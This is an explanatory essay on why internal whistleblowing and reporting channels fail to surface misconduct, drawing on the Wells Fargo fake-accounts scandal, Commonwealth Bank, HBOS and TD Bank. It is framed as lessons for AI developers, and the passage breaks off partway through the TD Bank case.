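# Why internal reporting channels fail to surface misconduct before a crisis: lessons from retail banks for AI developers

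## What an internal reporting channel is and the stages at which one can fail

An internal reporting channel is any route an organisation provides for its staff to raise concerns, such as a manager, a telephone hotline, the human resources department, a compliance officer or a board committee. Organisations keep these channels because the people closest to the work tend to see trouble first. According to the International Organization for Standardization's guidelines, *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), organisations learn of a large proportion of wrongdoing from people inside or close to them.

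However, staff can use these channels for years without the people at the top learning what is going on. At Wells Fargo, a large US bank, branch employees under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts and issued cards that customers had not asked for. Thousands of employees took part, according to the *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks. Between January 2011 and March 2016, the bank dismissed about 5,300 people for such violations. Its directors said in Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) that they learned that number only in September 2016, from settlements with public authorities. Sixteen months earlier, managers had told the board's risk committee of 230 dismissals, and one participant wrote at the time that even that figure left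 the committee feeling blindsided.

Both sources had a stake in their accounts. The directors were explaining why they had not known. The OCC's decision concerned the retail bank's former risk officer, and the agency replaced its order against her with a settlement in November 2025, which Reg Report's *Former Wells banker wins reprieve from order resulting from sales practice misconduct* (2025) calls a reprieve. The OCC told Banking Dive that all its actions in the affair were warranted. Estimates of the scale also vary widely. The OCC's *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* (January 2020) alleged that hundreds of thousands of employees took part. But even if only the 5,300 dismissed employees did, it is puzzling that several thousand people knew about something that was news to the board.

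### Reports and other kinds of warning

A report is a concern that someone has put to a channel. Two cashiers discussing a concern over lunch have not made a report, even if they are right, because neither has a duty to act on it. ISO asks for a reasonable belief that the information is true, which is much less than proof. It defines wrongdoing as an act or omission that can cause harm, including harm that has not happened yet. The person may report openly, confidentially (the recipient knows the name but limits who else learns it), or anonymously. Anonymity protects the person most, but makes it harder for an investigator to ask follow-up questions.

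Triage is the first sorting of reports by how likely and how serious the harm is. An investigation then examines whether the alleged conduct took place and who did it. ISO's guidelines divide the whole process into four steps: receiving a report, assessing it, addressing it and concluding the case. These steps apply to a single report, and ISO covers the analysis of reports in bulk separately, under performance evaluation. An organisation could therefore carry out all four steps well for every report and never ask why the same allegation keeps coming back. Root-cause analysis looks for what produces a whole class of incidents, and it needs different skills from an investigation and often a different department.

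Escalation means passing a concern to someone with more authority to act on it. The decision-maker is the person or body at the end of that path who can stop or change the conduct, usually a senior executive or the board. A concern can be fully investigated but never escalated. For example, an investigator may confirm an allegation and get the employee dismissed without anyone above the branch learning of it.

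In everyday speech a whistleblower is someone who goes to a regulator or a newspaper. ISO also uses the term for people who report inside the organisation, which is more useful because the same people often try both. Wells Fargo's former chief executive agreed in testimony to the OCC that employees had called the hotline, sent emails, held protests and approached newspapers. The practical difference is that managers can close an internal report but not a journalist's story or a regulator's file.

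Customer complaints can also warn of misconduct, though customers usually know less than employees. A customer who receives a debit card she never requested cannot tell whether it was fraud or a clerical error, and she doesn't know about the sales goal behind it. But customers have no job at the bank to lose, and there are many of them. According to the OCC decision, a Wells Fargo compliance review dated March 2016 found about 45,000 complaints over 21 months that potentially involved sales misconduct. If one department files the complaints and another runs the hotline, each may miss misconduct that would be obvious from both sets of reports together.

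Another channel is routine management information, the figures a business collects anyway, which doesn't depend on anyone having the courage to speak up. Wells Fargo tracked the share of new checking and savings accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum, and its directors reported that this share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. Such a fall can have many causes. An empty account may be a forgery, or it may belong to a customer who changed his mind. A falling rate is therefore a reason to ask the staff, who can usually explain it.

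### How a large bank should check itself

Banks have an elaborate system for deciding who should catch misconduct. *Corporate governance* (2026), guidelines from the Basel Committee, a body of banking supervisors, sets out the international version, called the "three lines of defence".

The business unit that runs the branch network takes risks and has first responsibility for them, including for the conduct of branch staff. Two departments that should be independent of the business then oversee it. Risk management monitors what the business does and challenges it where necessary, and compliance checks that the business follows laws and internal policies. Internal audit examines the work of all three and gives the board an independent opinion on it. Banks call risk management, compliance and internal audit their core control functions, but legal, human resources and investigations departments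 often do part of the same job.

The board's committees sit above them. The audit committee receives the key audit reports and should make sure management corrects the weaknesses they describe. The risk committee hears regularly from the chief risk officer. Much of the Basel text is about keeping these reporting lines independent of the people under scrutiny. The chief risk officer should report directly to the board or its risk committee and be able to meet it without executive directors present. The head of internal audit should answer primarily to the board or its audit committee. Pay in the control functions should not depend on the business line they oversee.

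Under the guidelines, employees should also be able to raise concerns confidentially and without fear of reprisal, and to take material ones to the bank's supervisor. The board should oversee the whistleblowing arrangements, and senior management should tell the board about issues raised through them. In the United States, under official guidelines, large banks should likewise set out the three lines in a written framework, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. Far fewer banks may soon have to follow these US guidelines, because in December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the asset threshold from $50 billion to $700 billion.

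The three lines of defense scheme exists because large companies spread responsibility for risk over many teams, which then duplicate some work and leave other work undone. Most listed companies have adopted it, though Schuett (2023) acknowledges in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that it has critics and that senior management can capture an internal audit department. The lines are separate checks only if the people in one do not depend on those in another for information, pay or promotion. Wells Fargo had all three lines on paper: the retail business, a corporate risk department and an audit department. But the retail business's own risk officer reported to the head of that business, and Wells Fargo's directors found that the chief risk officer depended on that officer for his view of the risks there, so two of the three lines in effect relied on one person's view.

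An employee's report can enter this structure almost anywhere. If she tells her branch manager, the report goes to the business whose conduct is in question. Calling compliance avoids that, and Schuett suggests internal audit as a further contact point for whistleblowers. Where the report enters determines how many people must pass it on before it reaches a decision-maker, and how many of them are reluctant to do so.

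### Five stages and a calculation

Wherever it enters, a warning about widespread misconduct has to get through five stages. Someone notices the conduct and sees that it is wrong. Someone reports it. Someone who handles reports recognises a pattern in them. Someone passes that pattern upward to a decision-maker. And the decision-maker acts. (One report of a grave enough matter, say an executive's embezzlement, needs no pattern. Thousands of small violations do, since each of them looks like a matter for the branch.)

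Some invented numbers show how quickly the losses mount up. Suppose that staff notice half of the cases and report 80% of those they notice, and that warnings then have an even chance at each of the three remaining stages. The chance that a case leads to action is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

or 5%. Out of 100 cases, staff notice 50 and report 40. Someone connects 20 of those to a pattern, 10 reach a decision-maker, and 5 produce action. No single stage here is a disgrace, and reporting in particular works rather well. That is why perfecting it would achieve so little: if staff reported every case they noticed, the result would rise from 5% to 6.25%. Making any one of the other stages certain would double it to 10%. A company that answers every scandal by advertising its hotline may be working on the one part that was already sound.

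The calculation has serious limits. Nobody has measured these rates, and changing one can change the others. Multiplying them is valid if each is the chance that a warning passes a stage given that it passed the earlier ones. But employees who have seen earlier reports lead to no action stop making new ones, so a low rate of action will in time lower the rate of reporting.

Warnings also repeat. If each of twenty warnings independently had a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With a hundred warnings, it would be over 99%. Under these assumptions, a scandal preceded by hundreds of reports should hardly ever happen.

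The most likely explanation is that the warnings' outcomes are correlated, because the same people handle them. If each warning still has a 10% chance of reaching the decision-maker, but the 50% chance at the last stage is now the chance that she is willing to hear this kind of news at all, twenty warnings have a 44% chance of producing action. Sending more can never raise that chance above 50%. One unwilling executive, or one risk officer who plays everything down, can block the twentieth report as easily as the first. Repetition helps most at the pattern stage, because a pattern is much easier to see in forty similar reports than in two, provided that somebody keeps them together.

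### Three kinds of failure

The stages at which warnings stop fall into three groups, and the groups call for different repairs.

A channel can fail because nobody reports misconduct. Staff may not see the conduct as wrong, perhaps because everyone around them does it, or they may recognize it and keep quiet. The usual remedies are training, protection against reprisal, and a way to report that bypasses the manager concerned. This failure is easy to mistake for an absence of misconduct, since the channel receives no reports in either case. ISO's guidelines, as quoted by the vendor Speeki, advise that an absence of reports "should lead to questions about the system's effectiveness".

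In other cases people do report, but the recipients mishandle the reports. They close them one at a time, store them where no one with authority will look, or send them upward in a form that hides what they have in common. Wells Fargo's audit department did mention sales allegations to a board committee in most quarters before 2014, including some from the bank's hotline, EthicsLine. But the allegations appeared in quarterly reports of 50 to 150 pages that also covered money laundering controls and the integration of another bank, and they did not alert the committee to the problem. Encouraging more people to speak up would only have made the quarterly reports longer. It helps to keep a common record of cases, assign someone to compare them, and set a rule for when a cluster must go to the board. Forwarding everything would not solve the problem, and the Basel Committee cautions against overwhelming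 directors with detail.

A channel can fail at the last stage if the decision-maker receives and understands the reports but nothing changes. She may think the problem is small, believe that dismissing the offenders has solved it, or depend on the revenue from the misconduct. Better hotlines and analysis do not help here, because she already has the information. The remedy has to change who decides or what consequences they face for the decision, for instance by giving the matter to directors with no stake in the business, requiring a written answer, or bringing in a regulator.

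Each of these failures leaves different evidence. If a confidential staff survey finds far more misconduct than the hotline has recorded, that suggests employees are staying silent. If the case files contain many reports but the board's papers barely reflect them, the information was lost on its way to the board. If the board's minutes describe the problem accurately year after year, the board knew about it but failed to fix it. Silence alone does not seem to explain the failure at Wells Fargo, since the OCC alleged that employees' complaints to EthicsLine rose every year from 2006 to 2014.

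A failure at one stage can also cause a failure at another. Employees who report misconduct and see no result tell their colleagues, and people stop reporting. By the time a new board investigates, staff have reasonably decided to stay silent because of what happened to the last people who spoke, but the board may mistake this for timidity.

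## The Wells Fargo sales scandal: what was known inside the bank and when

Most public information about who knew what at Wells Fargo comes from a report that the bank's independent directors published in April 2017. Four of them oversaw the inquiry and used an outside law firm, Shearman & Sterling, which conducted 100 interviews, mostly with senior managers, and searched more than 35 million documents. A data firm, FTI Consulting, examined the bank's account, personnel and investigation records directly. The directors say that management saw none of the findings until two days before publication.

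The inquiry had gaps because Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail business, refused an interview, as did her former head of human resources and the bank's former head of investigations. Their private conversations survive only in emails and other people's accounts. The other main source, the OCC's notice of charges from January 2020, sets out a regulator's allegations. Both sources trace the misconduct to at least 2002 and attribute it to the sales goals, but they differ over motive. The directors thought Tolstedt probably withheld information so that she could deal with the problem on her own terms, whereas the OCC alleged that senior executives tolerated the misconduct because the sales model was so profitable.

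### The sales model

Wells Fargo's sales culture came largely from Norwest, the bank it merged with in 1998. Norwest tried to increase "cross-sell", the number of products each household bought. Wells Fargo had not tracked this systematically before the merger. Norwest also left each business to its own managers, an approach staff summed up as "run it like you own it". Tolstedt took over the branch regions in 2002 and the whole retail business in 2007. She and her head of finance, Matthew Raphaelson, set the branches' sales targets for checking and savings accounts, credit cards and other products, and kept raising them until 2013.

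People in the business called these targets "50/50 plans" because executives expected only half the regions to meet them. Each region passed its goal down to its branches, and managers ranked everyone against each other. Daily and monthly reports known as Motivators listed the rankings, and bankers could check their own scorecards at any hour. Daily targets went up in January. One regional president in Los Angeles had her district managers put on costumes and form a gauntlet, which each manager ran through to reach a whiteboard and report the number of sales.

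Many staff were driven more by fear of losing their jobs than by bonuses. In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $250 for the quarter, and one who made thirteen could earn $800. Witnesses said that the bank dismissed people for missing sales goals, though the directors could not establish how many. Shearman & Sterling read 1,341 files on employees who had been dismissed or had resigned after investigations, and found that these employees often blamed pressure and goals but seldom bonuses. Their explanations may be partly self-serving, as the directors conceded, because fear is a more sympathetic motive than money.

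Regional managers also pointed out at the time that each year's goal was based on the previous year's sales, including the worthless ones. In a hypothetical example, a branch opens 100 accounts that customers want and 20 that they don't. If its goal rises by 10% a year and real demand grows by 2%, the branch must open 132 accounts the next year, 30 of them unwanted. The year after that, it needs 41 unwanted accounts. At some point bankers run out of customers they can talk into a second checking account, and they can reach the goal only by opening accounts without asking.

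To measure quality, the bank tracked the funding rate, the share of new accounts into which customers put money. From 2010, district managers could lose part of their bonus if the rate fell below 85%. But staff could fake this rate as well as sales. They moved a customer's money from an existing account into a new one, or deposited their own money and then withdrew it, which the bank called simulated funding. The consultancy PwC later identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts, opened between May 2011 and July 2015, that staff may have funded this way and that customers may not have authorised. Some employees also undermined the bank's satisfaction surveys by entering false telephone numbers for customers who might complain. At one branch, this led to the deletion of at least 192 customers' numbers.

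The fake accounts hardly changed the figure that executives cared about most, the number of products per household, which the bank reported as 6.16 at the end of 2013. FTI recalculated the figure without any of the unfunded accounts, accounts with suspected simulated funding or suspect credit cards, which lowered it by at most 0.04 in any quarter. The OCC alleged that unauthorised products inflated the metric and with it the share price. On FTI's numbers the inflation was tiny, although it did turn one flat quarter into a rising one. The executives therefore had little to gain from the fake accounts themselves. They were protecting the sales goals, which they believed produced genuine sales. The OCC agreed that the goals did so, alleging that the pressure brought in more legitimate business than the bank could otherwise have won.

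### The numbers from 2000 to 2016

Wells Fargo's investigators counted 63 cases of "sales gaming" in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004, while dismissals for it rose from 21 to a projected 223. In 2002 they found that almost an entire branch in Colorado had cheated during a promotional campaign, and some staff had issued debit cards without customers' consent. The bank's insurance against staff dishonesty would normally have required it to dismiss everyone involved. Several lost their jobs, but dismissing the rest would have emptied most of the branch, so the bank obtained an exception from the insurer. A task force then decided to teach employees about gaming and hold them strictly accountable for it. Two years later an investigations manager wrote a memo recommending that the bank reduce or abolish sales goals, but it apparently never reached the top executives.

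FTI's quarterly series, drawn from the bank's investigations database, begins in 2007.

| Quarterly count | Start of series | Fourth quarter 2013 | First quarter 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All allegations of sales misconduct | 288 (second quarter 2007) | 1,469 | 958 |
| Resulting dismissals and resignations | 61 (second quarter 2007) | 447 | 162 |
| Allegations likely to involve customers | 336 (first quarter 2008) | 1,050 | 730 |
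| Resulting dismissals and resignations | 106 (first quarter 2008) | 339 | 122 |

Allegations, dismissals and resignations rose faster than the bank's workforce, which grew over this period chiefly because the bank bought Wachovia, another large bank. Allegations per employee nearly tripled between 2007 and late 2013, and dismissals and resignations per employee quadrupled. The increases were smaller for misconduct likely to affect customers, with allegations per employee doubling from 2008 and departures rising by half.

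Allegations can rise because more people cheat or because more people report cheating. The funding rate, the share of accounts that customers put money into, helps to tell these apart because it doesn't depend on reports. Across the business, it fell from about 90% in 2005 to about 77% by September 2012, by which time it had fallen to about 71% in Florida. Greater willingness to report wouldn't have lowered the rate, so it is more likely that misconduct grew as the goals became harder to meet.

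The decline after 2013 is harder to interpret. From late 2013 into early 2014 the retail business paused its proactive monitoring for violations while it looked for their cause, and it used a threshold of 50 changes in three months when searching for falsified telephone numbers. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reports more generally that executives took steps that kept down the number of employees the bank flagged and dismissed. But suspected simulated funding fell steadily from late 2013 to mid-2015, and by 2016 customers were funding more than 95% of new accounts. Misconduct probably declined, though nobody can say by how much.

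### Who knew what

Sales misconduct was no secret in the branches. One employee told investigators that "everyone was aware of what was implied" when a manager remarked late in the day that the branch still needed accounts. Most of the employees the bank dismissed admitted what they had done. One branch manager had five relatives who held 81 accounts between them, including 24 in a teenage daughter's name. Employees who moved or were promoted took the techniques with them. One East Coast manager reported having learned on the West Coast to present debit cards as if they came automatically with an account. But the bank rarely disciplined people far above the branches. According to Wells Fargo's directors, the most senior person to leave over a sales-misconduct investigation between 2011 and 2015 was an area president, two levels above a branch manager.

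Some employees wrote directly to senior executives, and a few later told reporters that the bank had retaliated against them for raising concerns. The OCC quotes a 2010 letter to Tolstedt and the general counsel, James Strother, in which an employee warned of a sales number that "will force the staff to cheat". In 2012 another employee wrote to both of them that upper management had raised the goals to the "must cheat to achieve" level. This employee said they did not want an investigation of the branch, the district or the region, because the root of the problem was higher up. In 2011, thirteen dismissed bankers and tellers from California had told the chief executive, John Stumpf, that their managers had condoned the cheating and that it was going on across the business. Stumpf or his assistants passed such complaints to subordinates and did not follow them up.

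Regional leaders disagreed about the sales goals. In Arizona, Pam Conboy took her region from last place to first in two years, partly through intense pressure. She advised one district manager to work within the minimum funding rate of 87.5%, because insisting on fully funded accounts meant missing sales. Tolstedt held her up as a model, and other regions sent managers to study her methods. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast, and her team told headquarters that the goals were too high. At a meeting with Tolstedt in August 2012, someone proposed that second checking accounts should no longer count towards the goals. In 2015, another regional leader urged colleagues to keep objecting because "one day we will be asked why" those accounts had ever counted. Tolstedt did not agree to try the change until 2016.

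Tolstedt and Raphaelson generally took such objections as attempts to negotiate lower targets. This suspicion was understandable, because a manager whose pay depends on a target has good reason to call it unfair. But the objectors also named a particular product and the kind of misconduct they said it was causing, and the bank could have checked those claims against its own data. When Stevens took her concerns to the chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, in September 2012, Tolstedt told her to stop talking to him and "toe the line".

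The investigators and some of the lawyers could see the trend too. In July 2012 the head of investigations, Michael Bacon, wrote to senior auditors and others about "a spike in egregious Sales Integrity matters". Claudia Russ Anderson, the retail business's risk officer, had complained that his draft made things look much worse than they were. The bank's employment lawyers had recognised sales pressure as a root cause from about 2011. Around the same time, a project team led from the retail business's human resources department studied the problem, and in 2012 its leader recommended that Tolstedt's executives stop raising the sales goals. The executives lowered the goals slightly for 2013, but the branches still could not reach them.

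The executives knew that sales goals can produce cheating. In 2004 Tolstedt wrote to Stumpf that a bank that rewards daily sales alone is "asking for trouble". In October 2012 Raphaelson sent Loughlin the investor Charlie Munger's remark that high goals "increase the percentage of cheating", and described goal-setting as a balancing act. The misconduct had also affected an executive's family. In 2012 the wife of a member of the Operating Committee, the bank's most senior management group, received two debit cards that she hadn't requested. The OCC alleged that Tolstedt later asked the committee member to stop telling the story.

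The executives did not accept that the sales model itself caused the cheating. By late 2013 Stumpf knew that the retail business was dismissing about 1,000 people a year for sales-integrity violations, and he found the figure reassuring. In May 2015 he wrote to a colleague, "This is not systemic." When the OCC questioned him under oath some years later, he agreed that the cheating had been systemic since the early 2000s.

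### What forced the bank to act

The scandal became public after the bank's own controls caught signs of misconduct. In September 2013 a monitoring unit in the retail business noticed odd patterns of account funding and telephone-number changes around Los Angeles. The bank investigated and dismissed employees, and reporters heard about the dismissals. The *Los Angeles Times* published its first article in October and a longer account of the sales culture in December. For the December article, the chief financial officer, Tim Sloan, told the paper, "I'm not aware of any overbearing sales culture."

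The articles got the directors' attention after years of internal reports had not. Sales practices first appeared among the notable risks in the board's papers in February 2014, and the chair of the risk committee, Enrique Hernandez, told Loughlin to involve his department. The retail business cut its goals again, stopped selling products in packages and dropped the Motivator rankings. But Wells Fargo's directors later acknowledged that the goals for 2014 were still unachievable. By early 2015, management was telling the board that the risk had decreased.

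On 4 May 2015 the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank, alleging that unrealistic goals had driven employees to fraud and that the bank had profited from the resulting fees. Regulators stepped up their inquiries. Managers had thought of the misconduct mainly as employees cheating the bonus system until the lawsuit led them to recognise that simulated funding could cost customers money. They hired PwC to find out how much. In most cases it cost customers nothing. Among the accounts that customers never funded, 1.7% incurred charges that the bank did not reverse. But that figure does not account for the misuse of people's names and personal data, and the OCC put the bank's refunds from its review of sales practices at at least $42.9 million by November 2019.

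The lawsuit also made the directors less patient with Tolstedt. They found her presentations evasive, and in December 2015 two of them told Stumpf that she could no longer lead the business effectively. He resisted, and Sloan, by then president, asked for time to assess her. She gave up the post at the end of July 2016.

The bank settled with the City Attorney, the OCC and the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on 8 September 2016. American Banker puts the penalties at $190 million. The settlements made public the 5,300 dismissals. Five days later Wells Fargo announced it would end product sales goals in its branches from January 2017, and at the board's urging it soon moved the date up to 1 October 2016. Senators questioned Stumpf on 20 September, and he resigned on 12 October.

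Wells Fargo ended its sales goals almost three years after the first newspaper article appeared. Press coverage led to minor concessions, and the lawsuit led to the hiring of consultants and closer scrutiny by the board. The bank gave up its sales model only after the settlements made the number of dismissals public. Regulators were also slow to act. Russ Anderson told American Banker that the OCC paid little attention to sales practices before the City Attorney sued, and in American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, the bank's former chief auditor argues that the agency pursued him to distract from its own failures. Both have an obvious interest in blaming the OCC, but the agency itself says the misconduct had begun by 2002, which means its examiners did not stop it for fourteen years.

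### Penalties and their present status

The board dismissed five senior executives of the retail business for cause and withheld or took back more than $180 million in pay. Stumpf lost about $69 million of it and Tolstedt about $66 million.

The bank's heaviest sanction came in 2018, when the Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The cap lasted until June 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order on 5 March 2026, after two outside reviews of the bank's governance and risk management. This left the bank with no public consent orders for the first time in at least 15 years, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026). It still had one public enforcement action outstanding that month, a formal agreement with the OCC (2024) over its anti-money-laundering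 controls, unrelated to the sales scandal. By then, the fake accounts had cost the bank more than $5 billion in penalties, settlements and redress, as National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* reports.

Tolstedt was the only individual to face criminal charges. She pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received probation. The OCC banned her and Stumpf from banking. Stumpf agreed to pay $17.5 million, Strother $3.5 million and Loughlin $1.25 million.

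Three others fought the OCC's charges: Russ Anderson, chief auditor David Julian, and Paul McLinko, who ran the audits of the retail business. They lost before an administrative law judge in the agency's own hearing system. In January 2025 the OCC (2025) ordered penalties well above those it had first sought, but it gave up nearly all of that money before the end of the year.

| | Sought in January 2020 | Ordered in January 2025 | Settled later in 2025 |
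|---|---|---|---|
| Russ Anderson | $5 million and a ban | $10 million and a ban | $0, no ban |
| Julian | $2 million | $7 million | $100,000 |
| McLinko | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $50,000 |

Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025) reports that Julian and McLinko settled in April 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. Both accepted personal cease and desist orders. Russ Anderson settled while her appeal was before a federal court. Law360's *Claudia Russ Anderson v. OCC* dates news of the deal to 22 October, and the OCC announced it the following month. She may work at a bank again if she shows its president or chief executive a copy of the order, but she says she has retired.

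The OCC has not explained why it settled for so little. The agency had new leadership, appointed by President Trump, and the retired judge who had heard the cases guessed that the agency did not expect the appeals courts to support it. Russ Anderson's lawyers say the case never had merit. No appeals court ruled on the facts, so the settlements neither confirm nor refute the agency's allegations against these three people. They also do little to weaken the wider account of the scandal, which is based largely on the bank's own records and on sworn testimony. According to the OCC, Julian and McLinko agreed under oath that the misconduct was systemic and that the sales goals had helped cause it.

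Russ Anderson still defends the bank's record. She told American Banker that 5,300 dismissals over five years, across 6,000 branches, is fewer than one person per branch per year. The arithmetic is right, but the total includes only people the bank caught. She also maintains that Wells Fargo's sales practices were no different from those of other financial institutions.

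## Staff warnings at Commonwealth Bank, HBOS and TD Bank

Wells Fargo left its retail business to one powerful executive and a risk officer who reported to her, so other banks might have handled similar warnings better. Commonwealth Bank in Australia, HBOS in Britain and TD Bank in the United States all received such warnings. The evidence about them is uneven. TD admitted the main facts when it pleaded guilty to federal crimes, and an Australian Senate committee heard both sides of the Commonwealth Bank affair, but the HBOS case still depends heavily on the account of the man who lost his job.

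### Commonwealth Bank's financial planners

Commonwealth Financial Planning was an advice business owned by Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest financial institution. Before and during the 2008 financial crisis, some of its advisers moved cautious clients, many of them retired, into risky investments that earned the advisers bonuses. One couple in their mid-eighties lost half of their $5 million. The bank's compliance team had rated their adviser, Don Nguyen, a "critical risk" as early as 2006, according to *Commonwealth Financial Planning Limited*, part of a 2014 Australian Senate committee report. Jeff Morris, who joined the firm in 2008, told the committee that Nguyen had been widely known as "Dodgy Don" for years.

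Nguyen was not the only adviser who raised concerns. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial advice, wrote to the firm in February 2008 about 38 advisers who had the bank's worst risk rating. The bank had removed only 12 of them and reported only seven to ASIC. Those who stayed seemed to be the ones who brought in more revenue.

In September 2008 the firm suspended Nguyen. According to Morris, a compliance manager had caught him billing the bank's insurance arm for advice he never gave. Nguyen returned on 15 October with a promotion. Morris and two colleagues alleged that the compliance team had recommended dismissing him and that senior managers had warned it to back off. They said that dismissing Nguyen would have helped clients who were claiming compensation, and that if he stayed he could talk those clients out of complaining. They also alleged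 that the complaints department had agreed to treat each complaint separately and ignore a wider problem it knew about.

The bank conceded that the promotion was wrong but gave a different explanation from Morris's. It said that Nguyen would see fewer clients and be more closely supervised in the senior post, and that nobody knew at the time how much he had done. The senators called this "nonsense" and found Morris more convincing. Much of Morris's account rests on his word alone, and he was an angry witness, but a compliance officer's handwritten note from November 2008 supports his central point: "If pulled Don out, huge compensation issue for CFP".

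Two weeks after the promotion, the three colleagues faxed ASIC an anonymous report signed "the three ferrets". They did not approach the bank's security department or its senior management until June 2009. An earlier internal report would probably have added little, because the compliance team already had much of the information and the three believed that managers were covering it up.

ASIC did little better. It had agreed a confidential improvement programme with the firm in April 2008 and raised Nguyen's conduct at a programme meeting that December. The firm replied that it had received four complaints about him, had resolved three and was supervising him closely. ASIC told the whistleblowers only that it was considering the matter. It later admitted to the senators that it had trusted the firm too much.

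In May 2009 the whistleblowers went to a trade publication, *Investor Daily*. The firm suspended Nguyen shortly after an article named him, told him to resign in June and reported him to ASIC in July. The bank maintained that the articles were only one factor and that an investigation had already begun. ASIC demanded Nguyen's files in March 2010, a month after the whistleblowers had turned up at its office and, as the Parliament of Australia committee noted, nearly 17 months after the fax.

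The bank's board seems to have known very little of this. ASIC had believed that the improvement programme reported to the board, but when the bank searched its minutes, the first mention it found was from July 2009, fifteen months after the programme began. Managers had the authority and enough information to dismiss Nguyen but promoted him, and the directors who could have overruled them did not hear about the warning.

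### The 2018 inquiry into Commonwealth Bank

In 2017 Australia's financial-crime agency, AUSTRAC, took Commonwealth Bank to court over its money-laundering controls. The country's banking supervisor then commissioned an inquiry into how the bank was run. *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) left out financial planning and concentrated on the previous five years, so it covers different problems in a later period. It assessed separately how well the bank found problems, passed them upward and fixed them, and concluded that the bank was worst at fixing them.

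The bank's chief executive for most of those years had urged staff to speak up, and the campaign probably worked. The bank identified 24% more issues in 2016, mainly because the business units logged more of them. But many of the new entries described symptoms of the same few problems, and the bank was poor at connecting them. According to a 2015 board paper, it examined 3.4% of customer complaints for signs of a wider problem, and two years later it had one full-time employee doing this work.

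The time Commonwealth Bank took to resolve its most serious issues rose from 200 to 275 days over three years. Laker and colleagues blamed weak follow-up, including by the board's audit committee.

The money-laundering controls are the clearest example. Internal auditors gave them the worst rating, Red, in 2013, 2015 and 2016. In 2015 they wrote that an issue from the 2013 report had not progressed because nobody owned the processes involved. The auditors took the problem to the board's audit committee, which is about as far as an internal warning can go, but the committee's members relied on summaries. They did not routinely receive or ask for the full Red reports, or make the responsible managers come and explain themselves.

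Another repair, to control gaps in one business unit, took more than six years. Managers learned of the gaps in December 2011 and did nothing until the supervisor required action a year later. They started a project in May 2013 and ended it in January 2015, although internal audit had found insufficient evidence that some of the gaps were closed. They resumed it only after a Red report that October, and the gaps were confirmed closed in March 2018.

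The audit committee's minutes recorded that managers had often known about a problem already but needed an auditor or regulator to prompt them to fix it. Funding was part of the reason, because the bank gave priority funding to risk projects only once it rated the underlying issue as high, and the finance staff who vetted compliance proposals asked whether the bank had ever paid fines over the matter. One interviewee described the regulator's letters as "ammunition" for getting a budget.

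In every whistleblowing case that the panel reviewed, the bank had followed its policy and handled the complaint properly. However, lower-ranking managers had less confidence in the formal channel. Among executive general managers, 95% agreed that the bank would protect them if they reported misconduct confidentially, compared with 68% of middle managers. Executives who judge a channel by their own confidence in it will overestimate how much their staff trust it.

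In February 2019, a royal commission into misconduct across Australia's financial industry, led by the former judge Kenneth Hayne, more bluntly held boards and senior managers primarily responsible. It attributed most of the misconduct to companies pursuing profit and individuals pursuing pay. If that is right, better procedures for handling issues would have achieved little unless the incentives also changed. Commonwealth Bank announced in its *Prudential Inquiry update 13th report* (2021) that it had completed its plan for carrying out the 2018 recommendations, though its chief executive, Matt Comyn, acknowledged that it still had to show the changes would last.

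### Paul Moore at HBOS

HBOS was a large British bank that the Treasury had to rescue in 2008, before Lloyds took it over. According to Bright Law's *Case study*, the government's investment cost £20.5 billion, and some years later the market value of its stake was still £5 billion below that.

Paul Moore had been the bank's head of regulatory risk, responsible for checking that its businesses followed the financial regulator's rules. He told a parliamentary committee in February 2009 that the chief executive, Sir James Crosby, had dismissed him for warning the board that sales were growing faster than the bank's controls could handle. Challenging the business was Moore's job, and he had access to the directors, so he did not need a hotline.

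HBOS denied his account, pointing out that the accountancy firm KPMG had investigated his allegations in 2005 and found no merit in them, and that the regulator had accepted the result. Moore objected that KPMG was also the bank's auditor and so had a relationship to protect. KPMG's role as auditor does not show that its findings were wrong, but the review that closed the matter did come from a firm the bank was paying for other work.

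In April 2013, a different inquiry, by the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, reported on the collapse of HBOS. It described the board as "a model of self-delusion, of the triumph of process over purpose" (quoted in Corporate Law and Governance, *UK*, 2013). In *HBOS collapse*, a newspaper article whose headline described him as "finally vindicated", Moore (2015) argued that the authorities should look beyond the ten directors then in question to all earlier directors and senior managers.

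Moore was only partly vindicated. According to UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"* (2013), the losses that would have made the bank insolvent came from its corporate, international and treasury divisions. Moore had warned about a sales culture that had outpaced its controls, not about bad loans to companies. The commission's view of the board makes it more plausible that directors dismissed a risk manager who told them to slow down, but it doesn't establish why he lost his job.

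If Moore's account is accurate, his warning got through the first four stages and failed at the last. If the bank's is accurate, the decision-makers heard the warning, had it checked and reasonably rejected it. It can be hard for outsiders to tell which happened, as with any warning about a risk that has not yet caused harm.

### TD Bank and the customers everyone recognised

In October 2024, TD Bank, the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank, became the first US national bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, part of the plea agreement, the bank admitted what its staff had known.

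Most of the wrongdoers at TD Bank were customers, so reporting them should have been easier than reporting a colleague or a boss. Between January 2018 and February 2021, Da Ying Sze, whom branch staff knew as David, and his associates moved about $474 million through the bank. He deposited cash in other people's accounts, sometimes more than $1 million in a day. He also gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep them processing his transactions.

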